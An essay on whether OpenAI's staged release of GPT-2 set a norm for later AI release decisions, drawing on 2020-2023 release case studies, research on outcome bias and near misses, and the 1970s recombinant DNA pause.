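A norm differs from both precedent and imitation because it involves approval and disapproval. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), a study of how norms spread between countries, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. One such norm could be that responsible AI developers test their models before release. A developer could feel bound by it without knowing who tested a model first.

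Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the spread of a norm. Committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few countries to adopt it. After a tipping point, other countries adopt it quickly because they want approval or don't want to stand out. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach its first 20 countries, in 1930, and then spread to about 48 more in the next 20 years. Many norms never reach the tipping point, which rarely comes before a third of countries have adopted the norm.

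A norm of withholding powerful models depends on the few developers able to build them, so one developer's refusal to follow it can do a lot of damage. Similarly, a ban on land mines depends more on some countries than others, and gains little from the support of a country that neither makes nor uses them.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking at how people justify themselves to find out whether a norm exists. The United States refused to stop using land mines in South Korea, but it felt obliged to explain why, which suggests that it recognised a norm against them. This test is helpful for AI because companies publish far more about their reasons than about their internal deliberations.

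| Process | Why a later developer withholds a model | What it does if it decides the earlier developer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | An earlier developer withheld a similar model | It still has some reason to withhold |
| Learning | The earlier case taught it something about the risk | It releases the model |
| Informational cascade | It suspects that earlier developers had evidence of danger | It releases the model |
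| Norm | Its peers expect responsible developers to withhold | It withholds if it cares enough about their approval |

### How a decision reaches other companies

People who work on a release decision can take its reasoning with them when they change jobs. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* follows Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release. In June 2019 he described staged release to the US Congress as a prototype for responsible norms. He left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which later became known for its detailed safety policies. Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2's release, moved to Hugging Face. In 2023 Solaiman argued there that releasing weaker systems carefully sets a precedent for stronger ones, much as OpenAI had argued for GPT-2.

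Companies also write their decisions into policies, which can outlast the staff who wrote them, and lawmakers can then make those policies compulsory. For example, several companies were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act required large developers to do so. Once a practice is law, companies have to follow it even if they don't care about the original precedent.

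Rivals affect each other more directly. If one company holds back a model, its competitors can wait without losing customers to it, but if it releases the model, they lose more by waiting. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat such effects as separate from cascades because they change what a decision is worth, not just what people believe about it.

Journalists decide which version of a decision most people hear about. A 2026 article in The Decoder repeats the misattributed phrase "too dangerous to release", which makes the precedent sound more confident than OpenAI's decision was.

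### Did GPT-2 set the norm for later releases?

People often say that GPT-2 set the norm for how companies release AI models. For this to be true, four things have to hold:

1. Developers usually released their models openly before GPT-2.
2. They restricted access more often afterwards.
3. They did so at least partly because of OpenAI's decision, and would otherwise have released more freely.
4. They came to think that a responsible developer ought to restrict powerful models.

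There is reasonable evidence for the first two. Solaiman plotted prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that releases tended to be open until GPT-2 and more closed and limited afterward. Large companies accounted for much of the change. Google and its sister company DeepMind most often kept systems fully closed, while OpenAI most often chose something between closed and open. The main exceptions were Meta, which let researchers download its OPT-175B model, and groups founded to be open, such as EleutherAI and BigScience.

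The pattern does not fit GPT-2 very well, though, because language models with fewer than six billion parameters generally stayed open and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. The period before GPT-2 is also very short, and the list of systems is incomplete. Models were becoming larger, more expensive and more profitable at the same time, so the timing alone cannot show that OpenAI's decision caused the change.

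Solaiman cites a finding that only about half of natural language processing researchers thought developers should bear ethical responsibility for misuse of a system they had released. This disagreement makes the fourth premise doubtful for the field as a whole, although a few leading companies could still have shared a norm among themselves.

### Seven releases from 2020 to 2023

The third premise depends on why companies made their decisions. The releases below are the best-known of the period, and each could be explained by something other than precaution.

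OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI let outsiders use it only through an API. The company gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI also explicitly compared the release with GPT-2's, explaining that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is public and that with the API it could limit access to approved customers.

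This is the best evidence for the third premise, because OpenAI used its first decision to explain the next one. But the other two reasons might well have been enough on their own. OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft that July, and it could hardly have sold access to GPT-3 for long if anyone could download the model. The safety concern better explains how OpenAI managed access. It reviewed customers' applications before they went live and kept a waiting list until November 2021, although a shortage of computing capacity could also explain the list.

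OpenAI used a waiting list again in April 2022 for DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. It said it wanted to learn about the system's limits and possible misuse before letting more people in. It began charging in July and dropped the list at the end of September, saying that improved safety systems had made this possible. Midjourney had already opened a competing service to the public, and Stability AI had published the weights of Stable Diffusion about five weeks earlier. OpenAI's explanation may have been true, but competition may also have led it to drop the list sooner.

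Stability AI first offered a hosted version of Stable Diffusion, then published the weights in August 2022. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said he trusted the public with the technology more than he trusted a few companies to control it. The startup also had a commercial interest in openness, since free weights brought it attention and developers. It raised about $100 million that October. As precautions, the licence prohibited a list of harmful uses and the standard software included a filter for explicit images, though users could easily turn the filter off.

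Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, with a public demo in November 2022, presenting it as a way to help scientists keep up with the volume of research papers. Users soon showed that it wrote convincing nonsense, such as an encyclopedia entry on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down after three days but left the weights available to researchers. It was responding to obvious faults, and probably to bad publicity, so the withdrawal was not precautionary. The case counts against the fourth premise, because fluent false text was what OpenAI had worried about in 2019. Most of the harsh criticism concerned the model's accuracy and Meta's grand claims for it, so it is only weak evidence that some people held Meta to a norm.

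Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone, free and without a waiting list. It called the release a research preview that would help it learn the system's strengths and weaknesses, and said that experience with GPT-3 had informed the safeguards. In February 2023, however, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had worried about other companies releasing chatbots first, and that staff had prepared the launch in about two weeks.

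ChatGPT's success changed Google's behaviour. Google had developed a similar system, LaMDA, but had given the public only limited access to it. In December 2022 its managers told staff that a mistake would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's, according to CNBC. In January The New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users in March. If a norm had been holding Google back, it gave way within a few months of a rival's success. In December Google had explained its caution as a concern for its reputation, and that kind of caution naturally weakens when waiting starts to hurt the company more than mistakes would.

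Meta was more careful with its next language model, LLaMA, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to approved researchers, for noncommercial use, and said this was to prevent misuse. It presumably also wanted to avoid a repeat of the recent Galactica affair. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly online. In July, Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use them commercially. It argued that openness makes models safer because more people can find their flaws. Meta also stood to gain from outsiders' improvements, and unlike OpenAI, it did not depend on selling access to its models.

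GPT-4 is the strongest case for the influence of precaution. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 but did not announce it until March 2023. The company said it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model, and it brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers. One reason it gave for the delay was the fear of a race between developers. The forecasters it consulted thought a further six-month delay would have slowed such a race.

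However, some of OpenAI's work on GPT-4 before its release also made the model more useful, and Microsoft had been running an early version in its Bing search engine since February. OpenAI also refused to disclose GPT-4's size, training data or methods, citing competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

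### A safety precedent or a commercial habit

The Decoder quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who said in 2019 that staged release had not been very useful for GPT-2 because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might help because "it sets a precedent for future projects". The Decoder argues that a precedent did follow, but that the industry rejected gradual release and made a habit of testing models and adding safeguards before release, rather than withholding them.

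GPT-2's staged release seems to have set only a partial precedent. Leading developers mostly stopped releasing a model in ever larger sizes, with months in between to look for harm, but they still widened access gradually. OpenAI began to stage the number of people who could use a model instead of the model's size. GPT-3 had a waiting list for about 17 months, DALL·E 2 had one for nearly six months, and GPT-4's API had one until July 2023.

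GPT-2's influence on later testing and safeguards is less clear. People downloaded GPT-2 and ran it themselves, so OpenAI got little practice in running a model safely as a service. GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API, was a much more direct precedent. GPT-2 deserves credit for these practices only if it led OpenAI to choose the API.

The commercial explanation is that OpenAI would have made that choice anyway. Companies were already renting out software over the internet, GPT-3 was too big for most customers to run, and publishing it would have given away the product. AI21 Labs and Cohere also sold access to their language models through APIs, as one would expect if commercial incentives favored it. Meta and Stability AI, which had less to gain from selling access, published weights. How a company planned to make money would have been a better predictor of whether it kept its weights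 private between 2020 and 2023 than what it thought of GPT-2.

Commercial motives are a weaker explanation for measures that cost a company money or delay its products. OpenAI turned away some paying customers for GPT-3 and spent months testing GPT-4 while competition was increasing. A company might do some of this to protect its reputation, so these measures are only moderate evidence of a safety norm. API access would probably have become common without the 2019 GPT-2 decision. That decision plausibly made OpenAI more careful about who got access and how it justified its choices, but there is little sign that it constrained anyone else by 2023.

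### Which practices last from one release to the next

If precedent were strong in AI, we would expect to see it most clearly within a single company, where many of the same people release one model after another. Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026) tested something close to this by checking whether developers who had disclosed how they trained one model disclosed the same things about the next.

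Researchers examined 41 releases from 17 families of models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek. They scored each release out of 24, with one point for each kind of information its documents covered, including where the training data came from and how much computing power the developer used. Ten of the families had more than one release in the sample, which allowed 24 comparisons between a model and the next one in its family. The score fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, developers dropped a kind of information 38 times and added one 28 times.

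A few practices did persist. All 41 releases described the stages of training, so no family dropped that practice. Thirty-seven stated the training objectives, and the same number gave the amount of data. Developers disclosed much less about what the data contained. Only two releases gave a full enough breakdown by language, and none met the standard for reporting how far the training data overlapped with the evaluation tests. The items that lasted may have done so because they are easy to report and reveal little to a competitor or a copyright lawyer, although the study did not investigate motives.

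A score can also stay the same when the items behind it change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a family with public training data and code, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three items, including the type of hardware, and lost three others, including the total computing power used for the final training run. DeepSeek's score stayed at 6 for three releases and then fell to 5, 4 and 3.

These results concern documentation, which developers may treat more casually than decisions about safety. The sample also leaves out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Islam and Zaman counted an item as lost if the newer documents neither repeated it nor said that the older description still applied, so some developers may have kept the same practice without mentioning it. Either way, the effect is similar for anyone outside the company. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's training data and the share from each,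 but it published no equivalent list for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1, so a researcher cannot assume that the old one still holds.

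## What a harmless outcome shows about the caution before it

When a developer holds back a model and nothing bad follows, other developers have to decide whether the caution is worth copying. Many people conclude that it is not, by an argument like this:

1. A developer feared that its model would do harm.
2. The model came out anyway, perhaps after a delay.
3. Nobody saw the harm.
4. Therefore, the caution was unnecessary.

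The fourth statement does not follow from the first three. To reach it, one has to assume that somebody looked for the harm, that the harm had time to appear, and that the caution did not prevent it. One also has to assume that a single outcome is enough to judge a decision made under uncertainty.

The word "unnecessary" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model was never dangerous or that the developer should have released it at once. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, just as buying fire insurance can be sensible even if the house never burns down.

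### Whether anyone would have seen the harm

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the developer releases it to everyone, a dangerous model has a 50% chance of causing visible harm within a year, while a safe model causes none.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. After a year of full release, 100 of these would have caused visible harm. The other 900 models, 100 dangerous and 800 safe, would have caused none. A year without visible harm therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous substantially, from 20% to 11.1%, but that is still a high chance.

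The 50% figure covers both the chance that harm happens and the chance that somebody notices it. If observers miss half of the harm, the quiet year only lowers the probability to 15.8%. Some harms are easy to miss, such as a few thousand machine-written comments among millions of real ones. A lack of reports may also mean that few people are reporting. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, launched when NASA staff were reporting few near misses.

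Harm takes time to appear, too. If the danger is equally likely to become apparent at any point in the year, three months without harm lower its probability only to about 17.9%. Misuse that takes months to prepare would be even less likely to appear that early. OpenAI's last report on GPT-2 misuse, for example, came too early to cover the public release of the largest version.

### Whether the caution prevented the harm

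Now suppose that the developer gives the model only to vetted partners, and that this cuts the chance of visible harm from a dangerous model to 5% over a year. Of the 200 dangerous models, 190 would cause no visible harm. After a year without visible harm, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore 190 in 990, or 19.2%, only slightly below the initial 20%.

| What happened for a year, unless stated | Dangerous models that stay quiet | Safe models that stay quiet | Chance that a quiet model is dangerous |
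|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 800 | 11.1% |
| Full release, but observers miss half of the harm | 150 | 800 | 15.8% |
| Full release for three months | 175 | 800 | 17.9% |
| Restricted release | 190 | 800 | 19.2% |

If each restricted year carried the same 5% chance, about 14 quiet years under restriction would provide as much reassurance as one quiet year of full release. A trouble-free partner programme is therefore very weak evidence that everyone can safely have the model, unless the partners were actively trying to find the danger.

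A harmless outcome does not show what would have happened without the restriction. Comparing countries occasionally reveals this, as with the sedative thalidomide, which some countries sold while the United States did not. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a rival's release of another model, which helps only if the two models are similar.

### When caution is worth its cost

We can use the same numbers to judge whether the restriction was a good decision. If we assume for simplicity that all harm is visible, full release has a 10% chance of causing harm and restricted release has a 1% chance, so the restriction prevents harm in nine cases out of 100. It is worthwhile if it costs the developer and its users less than 9% of what the harm would cost, which is $90 million for a harm that would cost $1 billion.

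A developer that restricted 100 such models would see no harm from 99 of them. Ninety would have caused no harm anyway, and the restriction would have prevented harm from the other nine. The developer could not tell the two groups apart. Restricting all 100 was still the right decision, even though it made no difference in most of the harmless cases.

Weather forecasting is a useful real example because everyone finds out the next morning whether the precaution was needed. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer program advised participants when to salt, using different thresholds for different groups.

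| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Nights it advised salting | Nights it did so needlessly | Freezing nights it missed | Money left after following all its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $0 |

The best policy was wrong on most of the nights it recommended salting. A policy that was too cautious cost only $1,000 more, while the one with the fewest needless warnings was by far the most expensive. These results depend on the prices, and salting would have looked much worse at $4,000 a night. An AI developer who puts the risk at 20% is also making a much rougher judgement than forecasters, who can check their probabilities against thousands of earlier nights.

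A run of releases without serious harm does not prove that the risk was negligible. If each of ten models has an independent 5% chance of causing serious harm, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will. Even if each model had a 26% chance, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them caused serious harm.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

How a decision turns out doesn't always reflect how good it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people take this into account when they judge other people's choices.

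In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a heart operation would relieve a man's chest pain and probably lengthen his life, but it killed 8% of patients. The students gave the physician's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should affect the rating. Seven said no, but they had rated successful decisions more highly.

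The third experiment is closer to the position of a cautious AI developer, because students were also told how the rejected option would have turned out. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when they knew the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 when they knew it would have won, although he received $200 either way. People may similarly judge a developer's decision to withhold a model by whether a rival's release of a comparable model goes well.

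In the fifth experiment, outcomes led people to trust the worse decision-maker. Participants imagined another student drawing cards from two decks, where a red card won $20 for each of them. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the student drew first from the unknown deck, then switched to the half-red deck. Switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one, since a red card suggested that the unknown deck had plenty more. When the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

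These groups were small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online and found a larger effect. Participants, who each saw only one outcome, rated the decision to operate at 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Those told of a success also thought it somewhat more likely that most people would have made the same choice. If people react to AI releases in the same way, a harmless outcome could shift the norm as well as people's judgment of one company, by making an open release look like what any sensible developer would do.

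### Near misses and the Challenger launches

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In a study by Dillon and Tinsley (2008), *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

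Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, they gave all participants data about past failures but told only some of them about near misses. Those who knew about the near misses tended to choose riskier options. They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A company could likewise become less careful after several releases without incident, even if the risk estimate in its official documents stayed the same.

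Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people underestimate a danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Someone who learns that a hacker got past a model's safeguards but did no damage could conclude that the safeguards are good enough, or that the next hacker might do damage.

NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a well-known case of an organisation being reassured by near misses. The shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the joints of its booster rockets, but gas had damaged some of these seals on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nine years studying why NASA had kept launching.

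In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan explains that engineers investigated the first damaged seal and thought they understood the cause. The next few launches went well. When a seal was damaged again, a second O-ring kept the gas in, and NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of stopping to redesign the joint. Vaughan says "they continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk." Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers warned about the cold weather before the last launch but did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

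Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. People gradually come to accept something they didn't expect as normal because nothing terrible has come of it. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes the same pattern with Columbia, where foam from the fuel tank hit the wing.

According to Newswise, Vaughan found that NASA's managers followed the agency's normal procedures for accepting risks, and that this led to the fatal mistake. In *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that the shuttle was still experimental and that many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. A damaged O-ring therefore did not stand out as a warning until after the accident. The managers' decision looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time, and judging it by the accident repeats the mistake that Baron and Hershey's students made.

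The earlier flights gave NASA some evidence that the shuttle could survive damaged seals, but little evidence about a launch in unusually cold weather. Similarly, a developer may fix a series of weaknesses in its safeguards without seeing any harm, and come to treat such weaknesses as routine. That experience is weak evidence of how much damage the same weaknesses would do in a far more capable model.

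### False alarms and later warnings

When no harm follows a precaution, people may take the next warning less seriously, even if the precaution was justified. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. If it is strong, developers should save their warnings for the most dangerous models.

LeClerc's road-salting experiment also tested this. Among the 354 participants analyzed, trust in the forecasts averaged 2.33 on a six-point scale in the group with the most false alarms and 2.76 in the group with the fewest. But the group with the fewest false alarms did not follow the advice more closely, perhaps because the advice it received was bad. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, concluded that a slightly lower false alarm rate did not significantly improve people's decisions or their willingness to follow advice.

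Telling participants the probability of freezing did improve both. If the night stays mild, a plain instruction to salt the roads looks wrong, but a warning that gave a 30% chance of frost can still be right. A developer could likewise say it thinks there is a one in five chance that its model is dangerous. If nothing happens, it has less to explain than if it had simply called the model dangerous.

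The evidence from tornadoes is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a 2009 study by the economists Simmons and Sutter, compared casualties from 1986 onwards in parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a tornado is more likely to kill people in places where the false alarm rate is above average. He saw some merit in issuing fewer warnings, although forecasters would then miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take shelter.

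*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Its four surveys, with a total of 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States, found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. The actual false alarm rate in people's counties did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

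Simmons and Sutter's evidence is more direct in that it covers deaths and injuries rather than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. False alarms probably do some damage, but people seem to tolerate a fair number of them. LeClerc mentions hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would evacuate again, and another study that found more tolerance for false alarms among people who understood what had caused them.

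Restricting an AI model may prevent the harm that would have shown the restriction was justified. The public could then mistake a success for a false alarm and trust the developer less. By contrast, people can find out whether a tornado warning was correct, because the warning does not stop the tornado.

### What developers do not learn by holding back

Near misses tend to make people too confident. Avoiding a risk can make them too cautious, because if the risk was smaller than they feared, they never find out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

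In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that learners who pursue what looks good and avoid what looks bad correct only some of their mistakes. When they overrate an option, they try it and discover their mistake, but they stay away from options they underrate and so keep those false beliefs.

Suppose a developer's tests wrongly clear five dangerous models and wrongly flag 20 safe ones. The developer releases the five, sees the harm and makes its tests stricter. It withholds the 20 and never learns they were safe. Every mistake it discovers is a reason for more caution, even though most of its mistakes came from too much caution.

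Denrell extends the theory to learners who try an option less often without avoiding it completely. A developer that releases a model to only a few partners is in a similar position. It can learn that its fear was exaggerated, but only slowly. It can learn faster if other companies release comparable models, so the hot stove effect is probably most severe for the developer with the most advanced model, because that developer has nobody else's experience to learn from.

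### The case for treating harmless outcomes as evidence

Supporters of caution sometimes dismiss harmless outcomes too readily. Many harmless releases together show a lot, even though one may show little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that all the models in some class have a 5% chance of causing serious harm or that none of them has any chance. After ten harmless releases, the probability that the models carry the 5% risk falls from 50% to 37%. After 50, it falls to 7%. Biologists relied on a growing record of harmless experiments when they relaxed the rules for recombinant DNA research.

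Baron and Hershey accept this kind of learning. Someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns what is in it and can use that knowledge for the next draw, but only if the next card comes from the same deck. Fifty harmless models with roughly GPT-2's abilities are strong evidence that another model like GPT-2 would be harmless, but much weaker evidence that a model able to break into computer networks would be.

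Outcomes can also be evidence about the decision-maker. Baron and Hershey think it is reasonable to consider the outcome of a decision when the people judging it don't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to mislead them. AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, and a frightening warning can be good publicity. If a company repeatedly warns about models that turn out to be harmless, outsiders have some reason to trust its next warning less, even if each earlier one was defensible.

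Caution also has downsides that are easy to overlook. People harmed by a model can complain, but few people know when a delayed model would have helped them. These downsides matter more as the danger becomes less likely. In the earlier example, restriction was worthwhile if its downsides were at most 9% as large as the harm. If the chance that the model is dangerous were 2% instead of 20%, that limit would fall to 0.9%. A policy that made sense for the first model in a class could therefore do more harm than good by the fiftieth.

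The most serious objection is that no outcome could count against the developer's claim that its caution was justified. The developer can say it was right to worry if harm occurs and that its caution worked if none does. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* alludes to the old joke about a man who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away and takes their absence as proof that it works.

Probability theory supports this objection. In the earlier example, a restricted release had a 1% chance of visible harm, which would prove that the model was dangerous, and a 99% chance of a quiet year, which would lower the probability of danger to 19.2%. The average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the developer's initial 20%. Somebody who would become more worried after harm must therefore become at least slightly less worried after a quiet year. A developer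 can reasonably say that a quiet year under restriction changed its mind very little, but not that it confirmed the danger.

### What a developer would have to record beforehand

A developer can learn more from the outcome if it writes down its expectations before the release. If it waits until afterwards, it may misremember what it expected. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how likely that outcome would have seemed to someone who did not know. A written record also lets outsiders judge the decision by what the developer knew at the time.

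The record would need roughly the following entries. The examples are for an imaginary model that is good at hacking.

| What to record | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The feared harm | Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers | People could later argue about whether an incident counts |
| When it should appear | Within 12 months | Supporters could always say that it is too early to tell |
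| Its probability with full release and with restriction | 10% and 1% | Nobody could work out what a quiet year means |
| How the developer will look for it, and how much it expects to miss | Usage logs and reports from hospitals, which would miss about half of cases | A quiet year could simply mean that nobody looked |
| The cost of the restriction | Security teams at 2,000 companies wait six months for a useful tool | The caution would seem to be free |
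| What would change the decision | Wider access if outside experts fail to carry out an attack with the model | The restriction could continue out of habit |

The developer should date the record of its predictions and give a copy to someone independent, so that it can't change them later. It may have to keep some details secret to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI listed the misuse it feared from GPT-2, but gave no probabilities or deadlines.

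The record of a single release would rarely settle whether the caution was justified, because a year without visible harm is the most likely result even if the 10% estimate is right. Records of many releases are much more useful. Suppose developers had released 30 models in full, each with an estimated 10% chance of visible harm. If the estimates were correct and the risks independent, there would be only about a 4% chance that all 30 would be harmless. If all 30 were, critics could reasonably say that developers were exaggerating the danger.

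Thirty restricted releases without harm would not test whether developers' fears are exaggerated. If each release had a 1% chance of causing harm, there would be about a 74% chance that none of the 30 did. To test their fears, developers would therefore also have to record predictions for models they release in full despite some doubts.

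## Recombinant DNA research: rules relaxed after no harm appeared

In 1974, biologists who had recently learned to move genes between species paused part of the work as a precaution, until they could find out whether it was dangerous. No harm appeared, and by 1982 the US government had lifted most of the restrictions that followed the pause. The absence of harm was only one reason for this, and at first a minor one.

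### What biologists feared

DNA is the molecule that carries an organism's genes, and recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. Talbot (1983) describes a typical experiment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Many bacteria carry some of their genes in small loops called plasmids. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid and to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a fly, a frog or a person. In a test tube, some of the plasmids take up a piece of the foreign DNA. The researcher puts these plasmids into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. The added piece makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, so the result is far from an even mix of the two organisms.

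Researchers usually worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. They worried that a foreign gene could spread this way, with unpredictable effects.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned him to object that this would put the virus's genes into a bacterium that grows in people's intestines. Berg postponed that part of the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that there was already some reassuring evidence about SV40. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and the available data on several million recipients did not suggest any change in cancer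 rates. But those data did not show what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter now usually called the Berg letter. It asked scientists around the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Berg and his colleagues wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

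Scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By contrast, two students published a copy of GPT-2 about six months into OpenAI's delay. One likely reason is that molecular biologists depended heavily on public grants. Unlike the researchers waiting for GPT-2, they also knew roughly how long they would wait, because the letter called for an international conference early the next year to reconsider the question.

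### The Asilomar conference

The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists, 16 journalists and a few lawyers attended. One of the lawyers, Harold Green, told the scientists that their pause would set a moral precedent for how science should deal with such issues.

The scientists found it much harder to agree on rules than on a pause. Virologists, plasmid researchers and others each suspected that people outside their field would restrict it unfairly. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that any recommendations would become fixed in law. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, helped break the deadlock by promoting "biological containment", which means working with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

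On the last morning, the organisers presented a statement they had spent the night writing. Only four or five people voted against it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most experiments resume, with precautions matched to their estimated risk. For the safest experiments, researchers only had to follow ordinary hospital laboratory rules, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. The most dangerous ones required air locks, showers on the way out and specially weakened organisms. The statement also advised against a few experiments for the time being, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

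The participants agreed that protection should be strictest at the start. They described their risk ratings as provisional and expected to revise them up or down with experience. They also recommended regular health checks for laboratory staff, including blood tests, which would make harm easier to notice.

### The 1976 guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA at the Berg group's request. The committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended, then spent most of the year writing more detailed ones. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

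The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. They also defined three levels of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, required only the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses. For the higher levels, researchers had to weaken K-12 further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and show that it was unlikely to survive an escape.

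These rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, although nobody had demonstrated any harm in the meantime. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quotes the NIH's admission that, without firm experimental data, the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on." Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, later joked that its committee had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure."

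The guidelines only bound researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies chose to comply.

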